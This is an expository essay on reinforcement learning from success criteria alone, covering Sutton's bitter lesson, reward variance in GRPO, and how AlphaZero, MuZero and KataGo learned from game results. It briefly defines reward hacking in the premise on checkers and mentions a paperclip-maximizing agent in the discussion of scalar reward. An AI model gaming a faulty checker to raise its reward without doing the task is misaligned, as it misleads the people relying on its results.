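# Game rules and formal proof checkers as precedents for specifying only success criteria

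## Stating the goal and leaving the method to learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behavior to score higher. The people who build the system decide what earns a high score, but they don't need to know how to achieve one. The standard examples are two programs from the company DeepMind. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go using the rules of each game and the results of games against itself. AlphaProof learned to prove theorems using feedback from a program that checks whether proofs are correct. Many researchers see these programs as examples of a general recipe in which people specify what counts as success and leave the method to learning. Whether this recipe also works for tasks involving people, software and physical things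 depends on conditions it leaves out.

### Policies, attempts and rewards

In the opening chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a teacher labels each example with the correct response. A reinforcement learner has no such labels, so it has to discover which actions lead to reward by trying them, and the reward may arrive long after the action.

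A policy is a rule that gives each of the learner's possible actions a probability in each situation. For a chess program, the situation is a position and the action is a move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. An attempt, or "episode", is one complete run at a task, such as a game or an answer to a question. The reward is a single number that may arrive at any step. Training tries to maximize the expected total reward over an attempt by making actions that lead to high totals more likely.

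An outcome reward depends only on the final result. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, defines one with two values, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. A process reward scores intermediate steps. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) adds one for search agents, which are language models that look things up before they answer. The agent earns up to 0.25 for progress in retrieval, on top of the score for its answer. The cap ensures that a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one, but the bonus still reflects a view of how to do the task, which is that good retrieval leads to a good answer.

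Sutton and Barto advise against putting such views into the reward. In a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they describe a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and may find a way to do so while losing the game. They advise rewarding only the win, because the reward is a way to communicate to the learner what people want, "not how you want it achieved". However, Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, points out that a signal at the end becomes less reliable the more steps lie between an action and the reward. After a lost game of eighty moves, the result alone does not show which move was bad. Averaging over many attempts helps, as does a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation.

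### The bitter lesson

Sutton has also made a historical case for keeping human know-how out of AI systems. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. A researcher who treats computing power as fixed can improve a system only by adding human knowledge. But over a period somewhat longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, which favors methods that can use it. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem able to use more computing power without limit.

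The essay draws on four cases. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed twenty years later, when systems combined search with learning from games against themselves (self-play). In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, beginning with a competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton finds the same sequence each time. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first, but later stops helping and even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from more search and learning. He concludes that people should build in "only the meta-methods", the procedures that can find and capture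 the world's complexity on their own.

The history supports a trend toward less built-in knowledge, but none of the four fields eliminated it entirely. Plaat places the search methods behind the chess breakthrough among those that need knowledge of the particular game, both to reduce the number of positions searched and to score them. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution (the same small filter applied across the whole image) and certain invariances.

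Sutton's essay doesn't mention reward or who sets the goal, so that link is an inference, though an easy one to draw. Search and learning both need a way to tell better results from worse ones, and computation cannot supply it. No amount of search through chess positions reveals that people want checkmate rather than the longest possible game. A stated goal also contains no strategy, so it cannot become outdated as encoded strategy does. It looks like the one human input compatible with the bitter lesson. But in Sutton's four fields, the goal was never the hard part. Researchers could count games won, words recognized or pictures correctly labeled, and they disagreed only about how to raise the count.

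### The argument in five premises

A success criterion specifies which final outcomes count as success, but not how to reach them. The argument that a success criterion is enough depends on five premises.

1. **The criterion is faithful to what people want.** A learner improves on the criterion as written, gaps included. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot in a maze that earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and that shows no improvement with practice. Since a run ends only when the robot gets out, every completed run earns exactly 1, quick or slow. The designer wanted speed and never said so. A reward of −1 for each step before the escape repairs the omission.

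2. **A checker judges every attempt correctly and cheaply.** A checker is a program that decides whether an attempt meets the criterion. What training raises is the rate of favorable verdicts, which is the same as the rate of success only when the verdicts are right, a limit that *Instruction-Conditioned Motion Control for Robotic Arms* (2026) states for its own evaluator. Where they are wrong, the learner can raise its reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheapness matters because training uses up verdicts in bulk. The robot-arm study generated five programs for each of 640 instructions, and for 302 of the instructions some programs passed and others failed, so one verdict would have been a poor guide to how good the instruction was.

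3. **Practice happens in the setting of use or an exact copy, where the learner can repeat attempts without harm.** A chess program can lose a million games and nobody suffers. Sutton himself doubts that copies of this quality exist for the world at large. In a podcast episode, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student argue that the world is massively more complex than any simulator, so that a learner has to keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, the alternative is practice in the world itself, where a failed attempt can cost somebody something.

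4. **There is a large supply of tasks of suitable difficulty.** With a small stock the learner can memorize answers. With a badly matched one it fails everything or passes everything, and neither teaches it much. What counts as suitable also shifts as the learner improves.

5. **The learner succeeds sometimes from the start.** An outcome reward can favor one attempt over another only if their outcomes differ.

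The argument is attractive because none of these premises mentions method. If a premise fails, learning may still work, but people have to supply more than the success criterion.

### How often is "sometimes"?

Simple arithmetic makes the fifth premise precise. Suppose a policy solves a task with probability p and receives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its average reward is p. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so the average squared reward is also p, and the variance (the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward) is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.001, roughly 250 times smaller.

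Variance matters because many training methods learn by comparison. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model makes a group of attempts at one question. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage that attempt. When all attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model does not change. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, put the chance of such a wasted group of G attempts at p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 16, the group size in their main experiments, the formula gives these figures:

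| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that a group of 16 teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 98% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Mahrooghi and colleagues also prove that the size of the average update cannot exceed a constant times the square root of p(1 − p). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a steeper decline from an idealized model of GRPO with an error-free checker. Learning speed in that model is proportional to p(1 − p) raised to the power 3/2, so learning is about 4,000 times slower at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. The formulas are symmetric, so the learner gains as little from a task it passes 999 times in 1,000 as from one it passes once in 1,000. *LearnAlign* (2025) explains the product intuitively, with p measuring how often the learner sees correct behavior and 1 − p measuring how much room it has left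 to improve.

Such success rates occur in practice. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a pass-or-fail reward that only 21 of 6,000 answers earned. An answer with a rubric score of 0.92 out of 1 received zero, the same as a useless answer. With answers in groups of six, at most 21 of the 1,000 groups contained a pass.

If each attempt at a task has a 0.1% chance of passing, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one pass, so anyone with enough computing power can get a learning signal even when success is rare. More attempts are useless if the chance is zero, and the learner then needs help from something other than that task's reward.

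Choosing better tasks can help. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small second network to predict which questions would produce the most varied rewards, and gave the main model those questions. Drawing on more than three million mathematics problems, they beat ordinary GRPO with all five models they tried. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, reached 52.6% accuracy instead of 48.3% after the same number of training steps. This method left the success criterion unchanged. The heart study instead replaced the pass-or-fail reward with other rubric-based rewards, and 62.2% of answers earned some reward. A process reward also works, because the retrieval bonus in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* separates attempts whose final answers all score the same. Both reward changes depend on somebody's opinion about what partial progress looks like. Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward alone and put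 prior knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value function, so that the learner begins with some skill.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

The claim that the goal is enough can mean two things. In the strong version, a learner needs only the success criterion, with no examples, no initial skill and no knowledge of the task built into its design. In the weak version, nobody tells the learner what method to use, but people may supply other inputs, such as a practice environment, a set of tasks or a policy that is already competent.

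The strong claim that a success criterion is all a system needs in order to learn is false if taken literally, because learning also requires an environment to practice in and a supply of tasks. The claim becomes interesting in domains where the criterion comes with these. The rules of chess, for example, define both what counts as winning and the whole environment in which a chess program plays.

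Sutton and Barto's advice about initial policies commits them to the weak claim. *The Bitter Lesson* leans toward the strong claim, since Sutton wants agents that can discover, "not which contain what we have discovered". Silver and Sutton (2025) lean the same way in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where they expect superhuman abilities to come mostly from an agent's own experience rather than from human data.

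The weak claim is too easy to satisfy. A language model pretrained on many worked proofs may get no instruction on method during reinforcement learning, but its initial policy already contains a good deal of human method. Such a model's success is evidence for the power of a stated goal only to the extent that we can identify the other inputs and how much they contributed.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) states the idea most boldly, proposing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward in an environment. A squirrel that minimizes hunger, for example, needs perception to identify nuts, planning to store them, memory to find them again and some social skill to mislead thieves. On this view, even a trivial reward would produce such abilities in a rich environment, because obtaining the reward there requires them. In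 the paper's example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might study tides, use vehicles or found a company. As evidence that this already happens in a simple world, the paper cites AlphaZero, which received a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 or −1.

Silver and colleagues make concessions that bring their paper closer to the weak claim than its title suggests. They allow for innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle cannot learn by trial and error to run from lions. They do not guarantee how much experience a learner will need, and they hold that learning over very long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. Their kitchen robot maximizes cleanliness "as judged by occasional human inspection", so a person takes the place of the checker.

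*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects to expressing reward as a single number. Go has one clear objective, but a self-driving car has to weigh travel time and energy against harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. A weighted sum of such objectives cannot reach every reasonable trade-off, and a strict order of priority cannot be expressed as a single number. The objection about weighted sums has less force against an outcome reward, which can apply any formula to the final result, including a rule that a trip succeeds only if nobody is hurt. But somebody still has to write the formula, and Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that people may be unable to construct a suitable reward even if one exists in principle. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that consumes all resources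 to make paperclips. *Reward is enough* predicts that such an agent would be capable, but gives no reason to expect that people would like the result. Vamplew and colleagues would keep the objectives separate and have overseers review the agent's conduct and adjust the trade-offs after deployment, because they do not expect people to get the specification right the first time or people's priorities to stay the same.

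## How AlphaZero learned from a win condition

DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, learned from human games as well as from results. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can examine every continuation. To narrow the choice, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It was right on 57% of new positions, while the best result from any other group was 44.4%.

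In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people. A separate network learned to predict the winner from a position. AlphaGo combined these networks with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

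Human play also shaped the finished program, because the search worked better with moves proposed by the imitation network than with those proposed by the stronger, reinforcement-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### Dropping the human games

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it started from a network with random parameters, so its first games were random. After 36 hours of self-play it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match.

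That score doesn't measure the effect of the human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. A more modern architecture added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the separate networks into one added about 600 more.

Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of human knowledge. In the first, the team trained a network of the new design to imitate human moves. It started out stronger than the self-taught player and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. The second was with AlphaGo Master, which used the new learning algorithm but began from human games and kept some handcrafted features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11.

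Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the gain to the program no longer being constrained by the limits of human knowledge. The match against Master fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since Master also differed in its features and its search. Still, it is clear that a program can do without human games and surpass every program that used them.

The self-taught program also learned in a different order from people. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variations. But it learned ladders, capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

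### From a position to a finished game

AlphaZero applies nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several changes that made the algorithm more general. AlphaZero allows for draws, which Go programs could ignore. It doesn't use the symmetry of Go, where rotating or reflecting a position leaves its value unchanged, because chess lacks this symmetry. It also always plays its training games with the latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best.

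The network takes a position and outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a number, v. The value v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

A tree search then improves on p. During training, it runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the estimate to the running average for each move along the line. If the line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

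At every step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the move's average result so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network considers promising but the search has seldom tried:

U = k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, "total visits" is the number of tries across all moves in that position, and k is a constant. Suppose a position has only two legal moves, A and B. The network gives each a probability of 0.5, and the search has tried A 560 times and B 240 times. With k = 1, the bonuses are about 0.025 for A and 0.059 for B. The next simulation tries B unless A's average result is more than about 0.03 higher.

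After the last simulation, the search converts the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π, which is (0.7, 0.3) in this example. Moves that keep turning out well collect more visits, so π is usually a better guide than p. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating to 5,185, from 3,055 when it just played the move with the highest probability in p.

AlphaZero then picks a move at random according to π, and does the same for the other side until the game ends. Random noise in the search ensures that any legal move may be tried. The rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores each position with its π and z as seen by the player to move, so in a decisive game, positions where the winner is to move get +1 and the rest get −1.

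### The loss, computed for one position

Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, called the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The third penalizes large parameters to make the network less likely to memorize its training data, and the constant c sets the strength of this penalty.

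Take the position with two moves again. The network gave p = (0.5, 0.5) and v = 0.2, the search gave π = (0.7, 0.3), and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The first two terms are:

- (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64
- −(0.7 × log 0.5 + 0.3 × log 0.5) = 0.693, using natural logarithms

Together they come to about 1.33 before the penalty on the parameters. Training raises v toward 1 and moves p toward (0.7, 0.3). If the network matched both targets exactly, the sum would still be 0.61, because the cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of π.

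Suppose the player had lost. The first term would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, but the second would still be 0.693, because the win condition affects the choice of moves only indirectly. Training on the loss lowers v for similar positions, later searches visit the moves leading to them less often, and p is then trained to match those visits.

The indirect route helps with the difficulty Plaat raises of finding the bad move in a long game that ended in a loss. AlphaZero gets a target for every move, based on a comparison of the alternatives in that position. Nobody at DeepMind specified what a good move looks like, although these targets may resemble a process reward. They come from the network's own estimates, which training ties to the results of finished games.

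At the start, the network's estimates of positions are useless, and the only reliable information comes from simulations that reach the end of a game. The network can first learn to judge positions a move or two from checkmate. Once it judges those well, searches from slightly earlier positions become informative, and it can learn to judge positions progressively closer to the opening.

### Nine hours and 44 million games

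For each game, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. 5,000 tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks, generated the self-play games, and 64 newer ones trained the network. The chess run lasted nine hours and produced 44 million games.

AlphaZero's chess opponent was Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. Stockfish scored positions using features that people had designed and tuned, such as king safety and pawn structure. AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It had the white pieces, which move first, in 25 of its wins. At shogi it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and at Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

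Chess players were impressed, but some objected to the conditions. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers quoted Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, as calling the result "not particularly meaningful". Each program had one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to spend extra time at critical moments. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) carried the same complaint, noting that most competitions give a player a fixed time for the whole game. Romstad added that Stockfish was a year old, ran on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already analyzed. He expected many more draws under normal conditions.

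Romstad also called the four-hour figure highly misleading because of the hardware used. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware used in the match because he thought Stockfish was running on something like his laptop.

DeepMind answered most of these objections with a larger match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the results in *Science* in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. According to ChessBase's *Strategy University Vol. 4*, Stockfish now had tables of solved endgames and 32 GB of memory for analyzed positions.

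| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, with a draw as half a point | 64% | 57.5% |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. AlphaZero's lead shrank, but it still won about 26 games for each one it lost. It also beat the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book (a library of prepared first moves). According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero varied its openings at random in that match to avoid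 repeating games, which led to some losses.

The hardware objection is harder to settle because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use, and there is no obviously fair way to compare TPUs with the CPUs Stockfish runs on. But AlphaZero examined far fewer positions, about 60,000 per second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won the match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

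The exact margin between AlphaZero and Stockfish matters more to chess programmers than to the argument about success criteria, because Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player. Even a drawn match would have shown that a program can reach a superhuman level at chess when its only training goal is to win.

AlphaZero's style of play also supports Sutton and Barto's advice to reward winning rather than capturing pieces. In *Science*, Silver and colleagues report that it gave up pieces in several games for a long-term advantage. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero* that the program seems to value material less than modern players do. Rewarding captures would have discouraged such play during training.

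### An opponent that improves with the learner

The argument for stating only the goal holds only if the learner has many tasks of suitable difficulty and sometimes succeeds from the start. Self-play meets both conditions without human help, because the opponent in a two-player game determines how hard the task is.

If AlphaZero had trained from scratch against Stockfish instead of itself, it would have started by playing at random and lost practically every game, so z would have been −1 for nearly all its positions. The network would have learned to predict a loss everywhere, leaving the search almost no basis for preferring one move over another. Against a copy of itself, a random player wins as often as it loses. Even random games of chess sometimes end in checkmate, and each one that does gives the network examples of both winning and losing positions.

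Without draws, a player of any strength has a 0.5 chance of beating an equal opponent, which is where the variance p(1 − p) of a pass-or-fail reward is highest. Draws weaken the signal. If a share d of the games is drawn and the rest are split evenly, the average result is 0 and the variance of z is 1 − d. When nine games in ten are draws, the variance is a tenth of what it would be without draws. Strong chess players draw often, so each game of self-play provides less signal as they improve, though it still provides some.

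The supply of tasks also has no fixed limit, since each game leads to new positions, and this variety helps prevent memorization. When Silver and colleagues trained a network for the original AlphaGo to predict winners from complete human games, it memorized the outcomes. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on others. Training instead on one position from each of 30 million self-play games removed nearly all of the memorization, with errors of 0.226 and 0.234.

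Plaat argues that self-play is also faster because it orders the examples from easy to hard. The program starts by playing against its own weak moves, quickly learns to beat them and then faces slightly better ones. He uses this to explain why AlphaGo Zero trained in days when AlphaGo had needed months. The two programs differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test this explanation, but smaller experiments can isolate the effect of the ordering.

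*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compares training opponents in Big 2, a card game in which four players compete to get rid of their cards first and a player of average strength wins 25% of the time. Patwa trained the same kind of learner against three sets of opponents, then tested each learner against three copies of a fixed rule-based player called Smart. The learner trained against its current self won 43.5% of games, and the one trained against older copies of itself won 40.6%. The learner trained only against Smart did worst, winning 37.8%. Patwa attributes this to a fixed opponent repeatedly leading the game into the same narrow range of situations, and says that older copies make mistakes the learner already knows how to punish. Each figure comes from a single training run on a laptop, so the three-point gap between current and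 older copies could be chance.

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. Samvelyan (2025), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, credits it with a natural curriculum of well-matched opponents, but warns that a learner may forget how to beat its earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always adapts to the latest opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. AlphaGo's training reduced this risk by drawing opponents from a pool of older versions. AlphaGo Zero's training used no such pool, yet Silver and colleagues saw neither oscillation nor forgetting. AlphaZero reached similar strength in every independent training run, although its training procedure adopted each new network without testing whether it was better.

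Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole position. Self-play can match difficulty to skill in such games because success means beating an opponent. The difficulty of proving a given theorem doesn't adjust to the prover's skill, so a beginner needs easier theorems first, and a person or program has to supply them.

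## What AlphaZero was given besides the rules

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that AlphaZero had "no domain knowledge except the game rules", but later in the same paper they list five kinds of domain knowledge that they did supply. Each item may state the goal, describe the world the program plays in, or suggest a method of playing. The distinction matters because the weak claim about success criteria allows people to supply anything except the method.

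| What DeepMind supplied | States the goal? | Describes the world? | Suggests a method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs laid out as grids | No | Yes | Slightly, through the network's design |
| Perfect rules for use inside the search | Yes, by scoring finished games | Yes | Only together with the search |
| Encodings of positions and moves based on the rules | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Exploration noise scaled to the number of legal moves | No | Yes, as a single count | Yes, how widely to explore |
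| A cap on the length of games | Yes, with a small change | No | No |

### The five items

The network receives a position as a stack of grids the size of the board. In chess, one grid marks the player's pawns, another the player's knights, and so on, for the current position and the seven before it. This layout represents which squares are neighbors, which is a fact about the board. It suggests a method only because the network is convolutional, so it can apply a pattern learned in one corner to the others. Convolution suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point and depend on adjacent stones. Silver and colleagues consider it less suited to chess, since pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the board in one move.

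AlphaZero's search uses the rules to produce the position that follows each simulated move, recognize when a game is over and score the result. The scoring is the success criterion, while the other two uses describe how the game works. Human players also know the rules, but AlphaZero has a simulator that can follow any line of play without error.

The third item covers details that a picture of the board leaves out, such as whether castling is still legal or how often a position has occurred, and the way the network represents moves. In chess, a move consists of one of 64 starting squares and one of 73 ways to leave it: 56 queen-like moves (up to seven squares in eight directions), 8 knight moves and 9 pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. That makes 4,672 combinations. This arrangement might help the network learn that a knight moves in the same way from every square. To test its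 importance, Silver and colleagues replaced it with a flat list of moves in chess and shogi. Training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical, so AlphaZero's strength did not depend on this arrangement.

Exploration noise makes the search try moves to which the network gives low probability. Its main setting is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250, so these values spread the noise over roughly eight or nine moves at a time in both games. The settings are advice about method, but a programmer who had never played either game could work them out by counting legal moves.

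The cap on game length slightly changes the goal. Chess and shogi games that exceeded the cap counted as draws, so a player who would have won later received 0 instead of +1. The program stopped Go games that exceeded the cap and scored the board as it stood.

The five items include no knowledge of good play, such as the value of a queen, the safety of a king or the first moves of a game, all of which Stockfish's programmers supplied. But the list also omits the tree search, and its only detail about the network is that the design matches the shape of the board.

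### Is tree search knowledge?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks these omissions hide most of what people contributed. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats a system's abilities as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as starting from a blank slate, but its programmers built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the structure of the board and the rules.

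Marcus compares the Go programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games. That system received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick actions. It had no rules and no tree search. Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go, and infers that the Go programs were better partly because of their additional structure. He had no experiment to support this, but AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,000 Elo points when it played without search, which suggests the same.

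One could reply that tree search and convolution are general tools. Silver and colleagues call their search algorithm general-purpose, and the history of computer chess supports them. For at least four decades, the strongest chess programs had used alpha-beta search, which evaluates a move by the best replies it can find. AlphaZero's search instead averages over many continuations, and earlier chess programs that searched this way were much weaker. A designer relying on chess programmers' expertise would therefore have chosen alpha-beta. However, the averaging method came out of research on games. Plaat dates it to 2006 and recalls that it worked much better in Go than the older approach.

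Marcus's objection adds to the case against the strong claim. It counts less against the weak claim, because tree search, one of the two general methods Sutton favors, makes a program look ahead and compare moves without specifying which positions are good.

The objection is stronger as a warning about scope. Marcus points out that DeepMind had reported no results for these programs outside games in which both players see the full state of the game. Each trained network could also play only one game on one size of board, whereas people can learn a new game's rules quickly. He expects the same machinery to work less well the further a task is from two-player board games.

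In a footnote, Marcus adds that he would be astonished if a version with neither convolution nor something that did similar work played as well after comparable training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a network design that doesn't rely on convolutional layers. It reached the level of top human players when it ran 32,768 simulations per move, and won two of three games against professionals. But it was slower to train than a convolutional program, and weaker when given the same amount of computing during play. Convolution therefore isn't necessary for strong Go, but Marcus was right that it saves a lot of computing.

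### Learning the simulator

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, tested whether the program needed an exact simulator for its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a learned one that has three parts:

- The first part turns the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
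- The second part takes a hidden state and an imagined move and produces the next hidden state. It also predicts any reward earned along the way.
- The third part reads move probabilities and an expected result from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

The search works much as before, except that it moves between hidden states instead of board positions. During training, the program starts from a position in a finished game and feeds the next five moves from that game into the second part. At each step it compares its predictions with the move probabilities from the search at that point and with the result of the game. A hidden state only has to contain what the program needs to predict good moves and results, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

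MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. Its learned simulator also worked well in longer searches than those used in training. In Go, MuZero matched a program that had the real rules even at 10 seconds per move, about 100 times its search time in training.

Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero achieved this without any knowledge of the game rules. That is accurate for the moves it imagined during search, but MuZero still relied on the rules in other ways. It played its training games in a perfect simulator of each game, which applied every move, ended the game and reported the winner. Before each search, it received the list of legal moves in the current position. The designers also chose the encodings of boards and moves with the rules in mind. In chess, they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of 8 so that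 it could predict draws correctly, since a game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. MuZero also kept AlphaZero's tree search and convolutional layers. The one item it removed from AlphaZero's list was the use of a simulator for planning.

The same work also answers part of Marcus's challenge about scope. With a few adjustments, MuZero played 57 Atari games from the screen image and outscored the previous best system in 42 of them. Tree search proved useful during training, although Marcus had thought it was of little value in such games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a version that learned without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

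Atari games also show that a system can fail to learn when success is too rare. Most of them award points throughout play, so a beginner soon earns some. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must complete a long series of correct actions before earning any points. Random play and fully trained MuZero both scored 0, while the human comparison score was 4,753.

### More information from the same result

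AlphaZero learned from a single number per game. KataGo, a Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), shows how much extra computing this restriction required. Like AlphaZero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games, but its network learned to predict the final margin and who would own each intersection on the board, as well as the winner. In Go, each intersection that a player occupies or surrounds at the end is worth one point, and the higher total wins.

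Suppose a program loses because it misjudged one corner. The result shows only that something in its assessment was wrong. The ownership record has 361 entries, one for each point of a full-size board, so training can correct the judgment of that corner and leave the rest alone. Wu suggests that a network will generally learn faster if it also predicts the smaller events that make up an outcome.

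To measure each component's effect, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out a different component each time. Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. It needed 1.55 times as much without a set of Go-specific aids, most of them extra inputs such as a marker for stones that a ladder can capture. The product of these two factors is about 2.6. Four improvements not specific to Go, including a better division of search effort between moves, contributed a further factor of about 3.6.

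In the full run, KataGo used about 27 graphics processors for 19 days, or 1.4 processor-years. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had used about 74 processor-years. Part of this fiftyfold reduction in computation may come from engineering differences that Wu could not test separately.

The rules determine ownership and score from the final board, so both describe the final outcome in more detail. They are not process rewards, and the ownership target rewards no particular move. To use them, the programmer only has to know that a Go result is a sum over points. Chess has no equivalent, because checkmate is not a sum. The Go-specific inputs, by contrast, reflect what human players have found worth noticing. KataGo's search also departs slightly from the pure goal of winning by adding a small bonus for a larger margin. Wu included this bonus to make the program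 more useful for analyzing human games and for games in which one side starts with an advantage.

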